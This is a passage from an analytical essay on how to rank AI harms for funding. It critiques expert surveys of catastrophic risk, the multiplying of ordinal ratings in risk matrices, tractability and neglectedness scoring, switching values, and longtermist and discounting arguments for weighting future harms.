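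It was also unclear whether to subtract benefits from harms. A panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. Another asked whether to compare AI with the most plausible alternative. The example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that is too optimistic for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover, it is unclear whether all of those deaths should count against the estimate.

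Vasco Grilo, a reader, raised a related problem in response to Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, which announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. The survey had no question about risks without AI, so its results can't rule this out.

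### The severity ranking

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the number of experts who claimed knowledge of the area.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 68 |
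| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 71 |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies or states that race each other and release unsafe systems.

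The order of the risks in the table means very little. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.05, and an expert's score changes by that much if she moves five of her 100 points to the next level. Each risk had 34 to 163 raters, far more than the three or four behind many IAPS scores, but their ratings can't separate risks this close.

Discrimination, privacy loss and misalignment are outside the top five. Experts gave misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave false information a 12.8% chance, yet it made the top five.

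This can happen because the score is an average of levels. One expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of causing substantial harm, a 30% chance of causing severe harm and no chance of causing catastrophe, which produces a score of 3.3. A risk with a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of minor harm would score only 2.9 and rank lower. The order reverses when the harms are measured in money. If substantial harm means about $10 million, severe harm $1 billion and catastrophe $100 billion, the expected loss is roughly $300 million from the discrimination and $30 billion from the other risk. Averaging the levels therefore favours moderate, almost certain harms over unlikely disasters.

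MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the results, sorts the same risks by their chance of catastrophe by default. In that order, false information ranks below misalignment and governance failure. A reader who sees only one of the two rankings could easily mistake its order for the experts' opinion, although the order also depends on the choice between averaging and counting catastrophes.

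Panellists could hardly use the two lowest levels for some risks, because a single death or a loss of $1 million anywhere in the world counts as "substantial" harm. One panellist gave no points to minor harm from competitive dynamics because a teenager had already died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. This may help explain why typical scores are close to 3 and the risks are hard to tell apart.

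Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and nobody asked the experts about the combined probability. The risk categories also overlap, so an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

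Experts also disagreed about whether a risk's rating should include the other harms it leads to. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its effects appear under other risks. Either rule would be defensible if the whole panel used it, but mixing them can move a risk up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

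With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, to 9% for misalignment and to 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm, also at 12%, now equalled the two leading risks. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. A funder who expects governments to take sensible precautions would therefore rank the risks differently from one who expects them to do nothing. The drops don't show which problems are easiest to reduce because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a risk that starts high has further to fall, and mitigations for some risks may already be under way.

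Experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. These risks include discrimination and privacy loss, which count as catastrophic only if they lead to "systemic oppression at global scale", a total surveillance state or large enough financial losses. A rater could therefore give discrimination a 5% chance of catastrophe without expecting any deaths.

### Concerns outside the scale

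Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the same five years, without using levels of harm. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Power centralization was chosen by 23.5%, disinformation and influence by 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities by 21.6% each. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have had about 12.5%, so the experts did favor some risks over others.

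How the list was divided probably affected the order. Disinformation is closely related to loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a basic picture of the facts. A combined heading would have received almost 44% and come first if nobody chose both, but would have stayed at about 22% if the same people chose both.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity. One explanation from Saeri and colleagues is that people overrate well-known risks outside their own field. Another is that experts cared about something the scale doesn't capture. This second explanation has some support, because the study defines overreliance partly as emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, and none of the ten areas of harm clearly includes these. For example, a teenager who stops seeing friends and talks only to a chatbot has not been injured, lost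 money or had his civil rights violated.

Without a scale, the experts could also apply their own weights. One chose biased performance, the loss of consensus reality and fraud because they were "already materialising". Another left out privacy breaches, which the expert considered likely but fixable, and chose overreliance and dangerous capabilities because they would be hard to reverse. The two differed over whether a problem deserves priority because it is happening now or because it may become permanent, and their comments don't suggest that they disagreed about how often privacy breaches happen.

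Neither the welfare of AI systems nor harm to animals had its own column. For AI welfare, Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. They left the AI welfare results out of their main charts and warn that the low ratings don't mean the issue is unimportant. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but thought that in the remaining cases AI systems might suffer far more than all the animals in factory farming. The scale stops at 5, so it can't represent this view.

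The severity score also does not depend on who suffers. In separate questions, experts rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for dealing with the risks. A funder who wants to give extra weight to harms to people with little power to prevent them would have to add that weight to the severity scores.

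### The raters and their probabilities

Each score comes from a different group, because experts rated the risks in their own field, such as weapons or discrimination. Self-selection may therefore have raised the scores, as it may have in the IAPS survey. If every group exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same, but we can't check this from the scores. The "top three" question avoids the problem because everyone saw the whole list, though most people then had to judge many risks they knew less about.

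Some panellists volunteered through a public form, while others came through invitations, colleagues' nominations and professional networks. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Among panellists who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America.

The panel's probabilities are also much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But the tournaments used a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, and a financial loss of $100 billion would not have met it. So the gap doesn't prove that the panel exaggerated. Saeri and colleagues do acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do, and describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe,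 not as measured frequencies.

They nevertheless argue that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable", and they cite American dam safety guidelines, among other frameworks. But a limit meant to protect people living below a dam is hard to apply to the survey's catastrophe category, which lost wages alone can reach. A fair comparison would require the panel's probability of a million deaths, which the survey doesn't report separately.

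### Age weights and discounting in disease rankings

Health researchers began arguing about similar weights in the 1990s. The Global Burden of Disease study ranks diseases and injuries by the healthy years of life they take away. It puts deaths and disabilities on one scale using the disability-adjusted life year, which counts a year lost to early death as one and a year lived with an illness as a fraction that depends on how serious the illness is.

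The original study, with figures for 1990, added two more weights. It counted a year of young adulthood more than a year of childhood or old age, partly because children and old people depend on adults. It also discounted future years at a rate of 3% a year. In 1997 the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson argued that both weights had unacceptable implications. The edition with figures for 2010 dropped them.

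Dropping discounting and age weights changed how much each death counted. Suppose a newborn baby loses 80 years of life and a 60-year-old loses 20. With 3% discounting, these losses shrink to about 30 and 15 years, so the baby's death counts twice as much. Without discounting, it counts four times as much. Diseases that kill small children therefore move up compared with those that kill older people. Removing the age weights moves conditions that are common among young adults down. Depression was fourth in the original ranking for 1990, but when researchers recalculated that year for the 2010 edition, it was no longer in the top ten. They had also changed the data and the disability weights, so the age weights and discounting explain only part of the fall.

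Health researchers could make this change because they had separate figures for deaths and illnesses at each age and only had to combine them differently. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with a larger number for the catastrophic level. But changing the exchange rate between deaths and dollars would require a new survey, because the experts gave one set of points per risk and did not record which kind of harm they had in mind.

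## How a score turns probabilities and weights into an order

A prioritizer who records probabilities, sizes and weights separately can change any one of them later and work out the ranking again. One formula combines them:

benefit = probability × size of the harm × weight × share of the harm removed

The first three factors give the weighted expected harm. The last, tractability, is the share of that harm that a fixed amount of extra work would remove. A foundation with one grant to give needs this factor because it makes the formula rank problems by how much good the money would do, rather than by how bad they are.

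### An invented example

Suppose a funder has $10 million and counts the benefits over ten years. It measures harm in healthy life-years (HLY), each equal to one year of life in full health. The figures in this table are invented, and every kind of harm has a weight of 1.

| Problem | Probability | Size of the harm | Share removed | HLY saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Certain | 2 million people a year each lose 0.02 HLY, or 400,000 HLY in ten years | 1% | 4,000 |
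| Misuse | 5% | 1 million deaths at 40 HLY each, or 40 million HLY | 0.25% | 5,000 |
| Loss of control | 1% | 8 billion deaths at 40 HLY each, or 320 billion HLY | One millionth | 3,200 |

Misuse ranks first, discrimination second and loss of control third. By expected harm alone, loss of control would lead by a factor of 1,600, with 3.2 billion HLY compared with 2 million for misuse and 400,000 for discrimination. It ranks last because the funder thinks $10 million would remove only a tiny share of that harm.

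Fairly small changes in weight reorder the list, even when funders agree on every fact in the table. A funder who counts a healthy year lost to discrimination as 1.5 years lost to misuse raises the score for discrimination to 6,000, which puts it first. Another funder leaves discrimination at 1 but gives loss of control a weight of 2, which raises the score for loss of control to 6,400 and puts that problem first.

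A score with a weight of 1 also depends on a value judgment. The 0.02 HLY in the discrimination row is about a week of healthy life, and somebody had to decide that being unfairly turned down for a job or a benefit is as bad as losing that week. A funder who thinks the figure leaves out the insult can raise either the figure or the weight, but raising both would count the insult twice.

The formula also scores a long shot the same as a near-certainty when their average benefits are equal. The discrimination grant would spare about 20,000 people a year. The loss-of-control grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, so it will almost certainly make no difference. Its 3,200 HLY is an average that includes that tiny chance of saving 320 billion. Deciding whether the two grants deserve equal treatment requires an ethical judgment in addition to the arithmetic.

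### Tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed this framework around 2013 at what later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. That version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives careers advice. It has three factors:

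- Scale is the good done for each percentage of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar represents.

Multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Scale covers the probability, size and weight in the formula above, and solvability and neglectedness together give the share removed.

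In the discrimination row, for example, suppose the world already spends $100 million on the problem and doubling this would solve 10% of it. If progress is proportional to the increase in spending, another $10 million is a 10% increase and would solve 1% of the problem, saving 4,000 HLY. If the world already spent $1 billion, the same $10 million would be a 1% increase and save only 400 HLY.

80,000 Hours favours neglected problems because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. It adds that neglect is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours still gives this factor too much weight. Some caution makes sense because a field may be neglected after capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do. A low solvability score should reflect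 this, but solvability is usually a guess, while neglectedness often comes from spending figures and can look more reliable than it is. People ranking problems can avoid this difficulty by estimating directly what a given sum would achieve, as the 2025 IAPS survey did when it asked about an extra $10 million.

The invented share for loss of control may be much too low. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that solvability rarely differs by more than a factor of 100 between problems. The argument assumes that each doubling of resources produces roughly the same amount of progress, and that somebody has a feasible plan. The table's shares for discrimination and loss of control differ by a factor of 10,000. If solvability accounts for at most a factor of 100 of that gap, the world would have to be spending at least 100 times as much on loss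 of control as on discrimination, which seems unlikely.

If the world spent equal amounts on the two problems and loss of control were exactly 100 times less solvable, the grant would remove 0.01% of the risk and save 320,000 HLY, 64 times as much as the misuse grant. A sceptic can reply that nobody has a feasible plan for controlling systems far more capable than people. If that is right, the argument doesn't apply. The close result in the table therefore depends on a number nobody can measure.

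Because problems can differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. It then adds the scores, which works because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The organisation is reasonably confident in a difference of four points or more (a factor of 100) and regards a difference of three points or less (a factor of about 30) as a close call. The three problems in the invented example score within 0.4 points of each other.

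The scale factor also includes a weight. 80,000 Hours treats cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point as equal to saving a billion healthy life years (HLY) each year, but doesn't say for how many years. If the savings last ten years, extinction counts as a loss of 1 trillion HLY, about three times the figure in the table, and the loss-of-control grant comes first with 10,000. If they last one year, extinction counts as a loss of 100 billion HLY and the grant stays last with 1,000. 80,000 Hours warns that such trade-offs are extremely uncertain and depend on value judgements. It also says its choice of measures isn't fully up to date with its own thinking.

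### Telling a high probability from a high weight

A funder who gives loss of control a 1% probability and a weight of 2 arrives at a score of 6,400, and so does one who gives it a 0.1% probability and a weight of 20. The first funder thinks the catastrophe is ten times as likely, but the second gives ten times as much weight to each healthy year lost in it. If they agree about the rest of the table, they publish the same scores in the same order and make the same grant, so nobody can tell from the scores or the order which funder holds which view.

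Economists have a similar problem when they try to infer people's beliefs from their choices. If a woman buys generous health insurance, they can't tell from the purchase alone whether she thinks she is likely to fall ill or expects money to be worth more to her if she does.

Because of this difference, new evidence can make the two funders disagree about the ranking. Suppose both come to accept a probability of 0.5%. The funder who started at 1% now has a score of 3,200 and moves loss of control from first place to last. The funder who started at 0.1% now has a score of 32,000 and has even more reason to put it first.

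The simplest remedy is to ask the funders for the probability and the weight separately. If they won't give them, their scores for a different risk with the same outcome may help. Suppose they agree on the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction and on how much a defence programme would reduce it. If one still gives asteroid defence ten times the other's score, the difference must come from the weight on extinction. This works only if each funder applies the same weight to every cause of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction by humanity's own machines would be worse than extinction by an asteroid needs a separate weight for AI.

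The importance question in the IAPS survey can't distinguish between these views. An expert who strongly agreed that research on an area would significantly reduce severe harm may have thought that the harm was very likely, or that it was fairly unlikely but the research would be exceptionally effective.

### Why ratings from 1 to 5 should not be multiplied

The formula multiplies amounts, such as years of life and probabilities. Many rankings multiply ratings instead, which looks the same but is a different operation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that a scale from "very low" to "very high" gives only the order of its levels, not the distances between them. The numbers attached to the levels are therefore just labels, and an organisation can use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, start at 0, or use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

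Suppose one problem gets the highest rating for importance and the lowest for tractability, and another gets the middle rating for importance and the second-lowest for tractability. If the ratings are labelled 1 to 5 and multiplied, the problems score 5 and 6, so the second ranks higher. If the labels double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the scores are 16 and 8, so the first ranks higher. With labels from 0 to 4, the first problem scores zero regardless of its importance.

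The criticism comes from a debate about risk matrices, tables that combine ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

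Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", but the small spills are rated "negligible" and get a medium priority, while the large spill gets a high one. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. A matrix could similarly underrate a harm like the discrimination in the invented example, which takes only a week of healthy life from each person but affects 2 million people every year.

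Cox found that matrices perform worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, and that their recommendations can then be worse than random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through the proof, concludes that a manager would do better to rank such risks at random. A list that contains both present harms and catastrophic risks fits this pattern fairly well, because extinction is unlikely but would do far more harm than discrimination, which is certain. Cox's result is a good reason not to use a matrix for such a list, though it doesn't prove that every such ranking would be worse than random.

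The IAPS survey, which multiplied importance by tractability, had the same problem with labels as a risk matrix. Access control, which restricts who can use a model and how, had an average importance of 4.75, joint third among the 76 ranked areas, but an average tractability of only 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two to get a score of 13.06, which put it 44th. With the same answers, numbering the five options from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would put it 48th, and adding the two averages instead of multiplying them would put it joint 36th.

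The top six areas in the survey keep their order under all three methods, apart from a tie for second place when the averages are added. They had high ratings on both questions, so the choice of method makes little difference to their ranking. It matters for areas with one high rating and one low one. Anyone who considers loss of control extremely serious but very hard to reduce would probably rate it this way.

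O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the ratings because they believed an area should do well on both questions to deserve priority. This is a reasonable aim, but they could express it without multiplying, by requiring a minimum rating on each question. They used a rule of this kind for their shortlist of promising areas.

They also listed access control separately, as the area with the largest gap between importance and tractability, and recommended larger and longer programmes for AI security. A low tractability rating may mean only that $10 million over two years is too little. A government with $200 million to spend should ask the experts about that amount before treating 44th place as a reason to fund other areas.

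Krisper recommends replacing ratings with real quantities and stating the uncertainty as a range. Readers know what a 1% probability of losing control of AI means and can replace it with their own estimate, whereas a rating of 2 out of 5 may mean something different to each rater, even if the probability is as much of a guess as the rating. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that exact-looking numbers can mislead, since different assumptions can greatly alter the result, and that common sense may do better than an incomplete model. It therefore also considers other evidence before it recommends a problem.

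### The weight at which the order changes

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a result depends on its assumptions. *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), guidance from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, demonstrates it with an imaginary public project called Willow, which needs an initial investment of £2 million and produces a net benefit to society of about £580,000. If the project's equipment costs 40% more than planned, the net benefit is still £432,000.

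HM Treasury also calculates a "switching value", the value an estimate would have to reach for an option to stop being worth the money. For Willow's initial investment this is £2,582,000, 29% more than planned. An official who expects the investment to run over by 10% can approve the project without settling the exact figure, but should not approve it if they expect an overrun of 50%.

In a ranking, the switching value is the weight at which two problems change places. A prioritizer can find it by dividing the higher score by the lower one. In the invented example, discrimination ties with misuse at a weight of 1.25 (5,000 divided by 4,000), and loss of control ties with misuse at about 1.56 (5,000 divided by 3,200). Misuse falls behind discrimination if the weight on misuse drops below 0.8. Each calculation changes one weight and leaves the others at 1. A funder who has already given discrimination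 a weight of 1.5 would need a weight of almost 1.9 on loss of control to put it first.

All these switching values are close to 1, so a small change in a weight can change the example's order. The catastrophic threshold in the Delphi study and the severe-harm threshold in the IAPS survey imply values for a death that differ by a factor of 1,000. When disagreements are that large, an order that changes at a weight of 1.25 is very little help in deciding which problem should get the money. If discrimination needed a weight of 5,000 to come first, most people could accept the order without agreeing on an exact weight.

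The probability of loss of control also has a switching value. If the weight stays at 1, loss of control ranks above misuse once its probability exceeds about 1.56%. A prioritizer can report both numbers by giving the switching weight for several probabilities, as in this table, which keeps the other invented figures unchanged.

| Probability of loss of control | HLY saved at weight 1 | Weight at which it equals misuse |
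|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32,000 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 1.56 |
| 0.1% | 320 | 15.6 |
| 0.01% | 32 | 156 |

In the table, someone who accepts a probability of 0.1% would put loss of control first if they count a year lost to extinction as a hundred years lost to misuse, but not if they count it as at most ten. If the $10 million removed ten millionths of the risk instead of one millionth, every weight in the last column would be a tenth as large, and loss of control would come first in both cases.

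## The ethical arguments for weighting one kind of harm more

A funder who gives one kind of harm more weight than another needs a reason, and most of the reasons come from moral philosophy. They concern which people count, whether it matters when a harm happens, how to treat very small chances, and whether some victims have stronger claims than others. Almost everyone agrees that people alive today count, so they are a good place to start.

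### What people alive today could lose

Someone who cares only about people alive today may still have reason to put catastrophic risks ahead of present harms, because a catastrophe in the next few years would kill people alive today. The invented example in the previous section counted only the 8 billion people now living. They had 320 billion healthy life-years (HLY) at stake in loss of control, and misuse on a catastrophic scale ranked first.

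In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley make this case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a combined risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

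1. The US government spends $400 billion over ten years on measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research.
2. This lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's chance of dying falls by 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
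4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
5. Americans who are already alive would receive about 80% of the life-years saved. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley consider most of these inputs too cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

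The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction, because it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. With the cautious values, the package breaks even for living Americans if it reduces the risk by about 0.077 percentage points, which is roughly 4% of a 1.85% risk. If the risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove 42% of it. If the total risk for the decade were 0.01%, the lowest figure that forecasting tournaments have produced for an AI catastrophe by 2030, removing all of it would repay about an eighth of the cost.

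The case for the AI part of the package is much less sensitive to the risk estimate. Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion of the total, which pays off for living Americans if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 52,000. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI is about 1% per decade, and the work would have to remove a five-hundredth of that. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate is 100 times too high, making the risk only 0.01%, can still support the spending if they believe the work would remove a fifth of that risk.

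The risk of another pandemic as bad as Covid-19 is enough to justify the pandemic measures, without any forecast of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

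A problem can pass a cost-benefit test without ranking first, though. Worldwide, a 0.1-point reduction in catastrophic risk saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $80,000 each. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates that insecticide-treated bed nets save a life from malaria for about $4,000. Someone who cares equally about everybody alive today would buy bed nets first, although they would have good reason to prefer the catastrophe package to most road improvements. Malaria isn't an AI harm, but a funder would have to compare fraud or discrimination with catastrophic risk in the same way, using the probabilities and the share of each harm that the money would remove, because caring about living people doesn't settle which should rank higher.

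### Whether people who may never exist count

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He said most people see a greater difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years and extinction would cut off almost all of human history. With 8 billion people alive, the last 1% is 80 million deaths, far fewer than in the other 99%, so his judgement depends almost entirely on people who have not been born.

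Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes this passage and adds numbers. If a billion people can live on Earth for a billion years, 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom states the assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person exists yet. He proposes as a rule of thumb that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

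Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. This view changes the size of the harm in the formula. Their most cautious estimate is 100 trillion future lives, based on 10 billion people per century for a million years. If each of those lives also counts as 40 HLY, the loss-of-control grant in the invented example scores 40 million instead of 3,200. Discrimination would then need a weight of 10,000 to match that score.

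People who hold a person-affecting view reject this step because they believe an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody suffers from never having been born. On this view, extinction is as bad as the deaths and suffering of the people it kills, and the score returns to 3,200. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this undermines much of the case for preventing extinction. They reply that AI could also do lasting damage without causing extinction, for example by helping a dictatorship become permanent. Billions of people would live in that future, and on many person-affecting views it is a loss that their lives go badly. A funder with such a view might therefore move money from engineered pandemics to the concentration of power, another catastrophic risk, without moving any to present harms.

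The reply doesn't apply to everyone, because a policy with effects centuries from now also changes who is born. A person living under that dictatorship in 2500 would probably not exist if history had gone differently, so it is hard to say that the dictatorship made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Partly because of it, Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that longtermists haven't shown what anyone ought to do, even if they are right about which future would be best. Greaves and MacAskill had argued that when the stakes are very high and the sacrifice is comparatively small, people ought to choose something close to the best option. In defence, they point to climate change. Most of its victims are not yet born, and any climate policy will change who they are, yet governments clearly ought to act. This is a good reason to give future people some weight, but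 a weaker reason to let them outweigh everyone alive by a factor of thousands, because people can support cutting emissions without believing that.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present people, but disputes calculations of the value of reducing existential risk.

Thorstad's simplest objection concerns background risk. Preventing one disaster saves the people of the distant future only if humanity also survives every other disaster. If the chance of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. At 10 billion people per century, that is 40 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion. Thorstad also notes that Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting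 that long, the risk would have to fall below about two in a million per century, while many longtermists put it at 15% to 20% for this century. Finally, he criticises estimates based on how many people a planet could support, because birth rates are falling almost everywhere. He cites one projection that 20 to 30 billion more people will be born.

The effect on a ranking is clearest in Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The table shows how many lives $100 of that spending would save under different assumptions about the future. The figures for 100 trillion lives and above are theirs, and the others apply Thorstad's corrections or count only today's population. Spending $100 on bed nets instead would save 0.025 lives.

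| Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people alive now | 0.008 |
| Those people and 30 billion more | 0.04 |
| 10 billion per century, with a 20% extinction risk each century | 0.05 |
| 10 billion per century, with a 1% extinction risk each century | 1 |
| 100 trillion (their most cautious estimate) | 100 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (their main estimate) | 1 trillion |

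For people alive now, spending on bed nets does about three times as much good as spending on AI safety. With 100 trillion lives at stake, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bed nets, but an extinction risk of 20% per century reduces that to twice as much. Even that advantage depends on the guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of the catastrophes, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard evidence. If it prevented only 0.1%, bed nets would do more good unless the extinction risk was below 4% per century. They also made the estimate in 2021, when the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it, so another $1 billion would probably achieve less now.

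Thorstad's criticism has the strange consequence that the more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries are, the less they should value preventing any single disaster. Longtermists can avoid this by arguing that this is an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad doubts this, but longtermists don't have to be confident of it. A 1% chance of a million safe years contributes a trillion expected lives, which is enough to save one life per $100. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the paper, mentions an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people. With a number that large, even a minute chance of lasting safety would outweigh everything else, so anyone who relies on the estimate has to defend basing decisions on such small probabilities.

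Public opinion gives little guidance on how to weigh the interests of future people because it changes with the question. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also told people to suppose that life in the future would be much better.

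Shulman and Thornley nevertheless advise longtermists not to ask governments to adopt their view. A government that put the loss of future generations above everything else would have to cut pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* similarly complains that longtermism requires sacrifices in the present. Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much to give. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for projects that mainly benefit the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation.

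### Whether later harms count for less

With a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 100 years counts about one nineteenth as much as a death today. At 7%, it counts less than one 800th as much. Discounting can therefore remove almost all the weight that longtermists give to future people. Suppose 100 million people are born every year forever. At 3%, all of them together count as much as 3.3 billion people alive today, which is less than the present population. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument for longtermism fails if welfare counts even modestly less for each year of delay.

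People discount the future for several reasons, and only some of them apply to lives. Money today is worth more than money in ten years because its owner can invest it in the meantime. A foundation should take this into account when it decides whether to spend now or later, but it doesn't follow that a child's death in 2126 is a smaller loss than one in 2026. Another reason is the chance that the future never arrives, but a funder who has already allowed for the risk of extinction would count it twice by adding a discount.

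The remaining reason to discount future harms is a plain preference for sooner over later. Greaves and MacAskill report an almost universal consensus among moral philosophers against applying this preference to welfare. Economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on the subject, 38% agreed that the rate of discounting for this reason should be zero. The best defence of a higher rate is that people may care more about their contemporaries, as parents care more about their own children. Greaves and MacAskill think that even this would not justify enough discounting to defeat their argument, and they seem to be right. Partiality may explain a gap between people alive today and everyone who comes later, but not why someone born in 2226 should count for only a nineteenth as much as someone born in 2126, since both are strangers to us.

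The choice of discount rate matters less over ten years, though it can still decide a close ranking. In the invented example, suppose the discrimination is spread evenly over the decade and the misuse disaster would come at the end. At 3%, discrimination falls from 4,000 to about 3,400 HLY and misuse from 5,000 to about 3,700, so misuse still ranks higher. At 7%, discrimination scores about 2,800 and misuse about 2,500, so discrimination ranks higher. A funder who copied the higher rate from government guidance could therefore prioritize the present harm without having considered the ethics of delay.

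### Tiny chances of vast harm

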